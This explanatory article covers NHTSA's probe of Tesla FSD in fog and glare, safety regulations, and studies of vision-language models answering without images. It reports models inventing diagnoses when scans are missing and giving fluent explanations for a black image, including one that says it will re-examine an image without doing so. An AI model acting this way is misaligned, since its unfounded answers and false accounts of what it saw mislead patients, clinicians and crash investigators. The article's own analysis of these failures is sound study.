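According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, the update might not have prevented the crash, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, but the agency said the available data raised concerns about both the original and updated systems.

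During an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a change to how its cameras handle glare, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If that is right, it could prevent some failures before any detection or warning is needed. It would do less for thick fog or dust, where light from an object may never reach the camera.

### What the regulator asked in July

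NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One requires Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off.

Suppose the system needs 2 seconds to recognise the fog and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver needs 2 seconds to take over. At 29 metres a second, the car travels about 130 metres before the driver brakes and 190 metres before it stops. Halving the recognition time would shorten the stopping distance by 29 metres.

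The letter also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Research by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a silent alert leads to slower takeovers. Tesla may have made the change because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. When degraded frames are rare, most alarms can be false.

NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct detections, false alarms, missed detections and correct non-detections for two versions of the detection software, along with the thresholds Tesla used. It asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused the system to miss more real problems. The four counts would be much better evidence of how well the system works than the nine crashes are.

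Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar generally penetrates fog and dust better than a camera does. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as a turn in the investigation towards the decision to remove radar. That may be right, but the document's title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

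NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements match what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Krisher reported in *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that the agency had earlier asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" over a similar concern. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

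### Tesla's reply

Most of Tesla's detailed reply is not public. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its first response in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). A later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts, false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". By early October, there was no public sign of a recall or a closure. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and an open analysis does not mean the agency has found a defect in FSD.

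Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, as FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports. This matches the system's Level 2 classification, and it makes the driver the only backup for a fault the driver may be unable to see. Drivers tend to become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) calls automation complacency.

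Tesla also cites its overall crash rate in its defence. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. That comparison is fairer than Tesla's one with the average US car, but people may still use FSD on easier roads or in better weather.

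Even a fair average could hide poor performance in fog. If 1% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and it crashed ten times as often per mile there, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than its usual rate (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09). Rare cases should therefore be scored separately, as they should in a driving dataset where most cars go straight.

The total also depends on which crashes count. Senator Markey's office criticises Tesla for including a crash only if FSD was active during it or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's July letter uses 15 seconds. If FSD switched itself off eight seconds before a crash, the crash would count under NHTSA's definition but not under Tesla's.

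### What safety rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design isn't good enough for the situation. A camera blinded by the sun is a typical example because no part of it has broken. Manufacturers who follow the standard must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, including foreseeable misuse by drivers, and reduce the risk. The standard doesn't set a maximum time for detecting fog, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

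The UN rules are more specific, but they depend on who is responsible for watching the road. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching. These systems must be able to detect conditions that shorten their sensing range and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing back control. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop itself, but unless there is a severe failure, it can't start to do so until at least 10 seconds after the request. At 29 metres a second, the car would travel 290 metres in that time, so it must still be able to drive while it waits.

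In Europe, FSD falls under a different rule, UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. According to Tesla Mag's *FSD et conducteurs endormis* (2026), it requires a car to monitor the driver's hands, gaze and head position, and to give escalating visual, audible and haptic alerts when the driver's attention lapses. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD under this regulation in April 2026, and five other countries have recognised that approval. Extending it across the EU was on a committee's agenda for 6 October.

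Monitoring the driver helps with the last step of the chain, but drivers can defeat it. Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées* reports that some Tesla drivers told NBC News they had used sunglasses or ordinary glasses to fool the cabin camera while they slept. Even perfect monitoring would show only that the driver was watching the road, not whether the car's outward-facing cameras still had a clear view of it.

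In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate suspected defects afterwards. The regulator may therefore learn how a system behaves in fog only after people have crashed.

### When a scan is missing

Hospital staff usually have more time than a driver, but a missing image can be harder to notice. When Gu and colleagues removed the images from the *JAMA* case questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 42 fewer correct answers out of 1,141.

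If a software fault stopped every image from reaching a model in a clinic with similar cases, the clinic could easily miss a 3.7-point drop in accuracy. Checking 100 answers would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Most of the harm would fall on patients whose diagnosis depended on the image. GPT-5 lost 28.6 points on the *NEJM* questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. If such cases made up 5% of the clinic's work and the rest were unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by 1.4 points.

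GPT-4o usually refused to answer those questions, and a refusal would expose the fault immediately. GPT-5 scored far higher, but it made each correct diagnosis without the evidence that clinicians considered essential. Invented findings can also lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. Asadi and colleagues found that when scans were missing, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result.

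These results come from published case questions, which usually contain a carefully written history. A hurried hospital referral may contain much less, so a model might lose more accuracy without the scan. The results also involve images that are missing altogether. A blurred or badly positioned scan might still show enough for a correct diagnosis, or it might lead the model to a wrong one.

Some remedies are ordinary software checks. Before a model answers, the system can confirm that the image file arrived, opens, isn't blank and belongs to the right patient. The last check matters because a model may not detect a mix-up, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrong images from the same field. Engineers can also occasionally send test cases without images and confirm that the model declines to answer. A radiographer can often repeat a poor scan, so a false alarm usually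 does little harm.

### Adviser or driver?

The strongest argument for VLMs in vehicles is for using them in a limited role alongside conventional perception. A detector trained on a fixed list of objects may have no category for a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic into the wrong lane, whereas a VLM has learned from a much wider range of pictures and text. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which a VLM generates a rough path and a conventional system, running at a higher rate, refines it. The car can keep reacting to nearby objects while the VLM processes the scene.

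This arrangement is safer if the VLM can make the car more cautious but can't cancel an emergency stop. For example, it could signal the car to slow down for an unusual scene, but couldn't mark the road as clear after LiDAR had detected an obstacle. Unnecessary caution is also a problem. If the VLM checked the road once a second and wrongly signaled the car to slow down 1% of the time, it would do so 36 times an hour.

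A VLM that advises a vehicle's obstacle detector adds less protection if both depend on the same camera. Suppose that in fog the detector misses 1% of obstacles and the VLM misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1% of obstacles. If the VLM misses every obstacle that the detector misses, it prevents none of those failures. A VLM that also receives LiDAR or radar data may be a better check, provided it has learned to use that data when the cameras fail.

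Supporters also value VLMs because they can explain a decision in words. An explanation might help a passenger understand why the car slowed down, or help an engineer find a mistake. But a model can produce a fluent explanation for an answer that had nothing to do with the picture. Given a black image, Qwen2-VL 72B generated an explanation that referred to a lack of visible signs of turning. The image-swapping experiment by Shi and colleagues showed that a model can also generate text saying it will look at the image again without doing so.

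An explanation of that kind could mislead a crash investigator. If a log contains "the road ahead is clear", the investigator can't tell from it whether the model received an image of an empty road or a black frame. The raw camera frames, the sensor status and the times of any alerts are much better evidence. The investigator can also rerun the model on those frames with the obstacle removed or the picture blanked out. If the model's answer and explanation stay the same, the explanation wasn't a reliable account of what the model saw.
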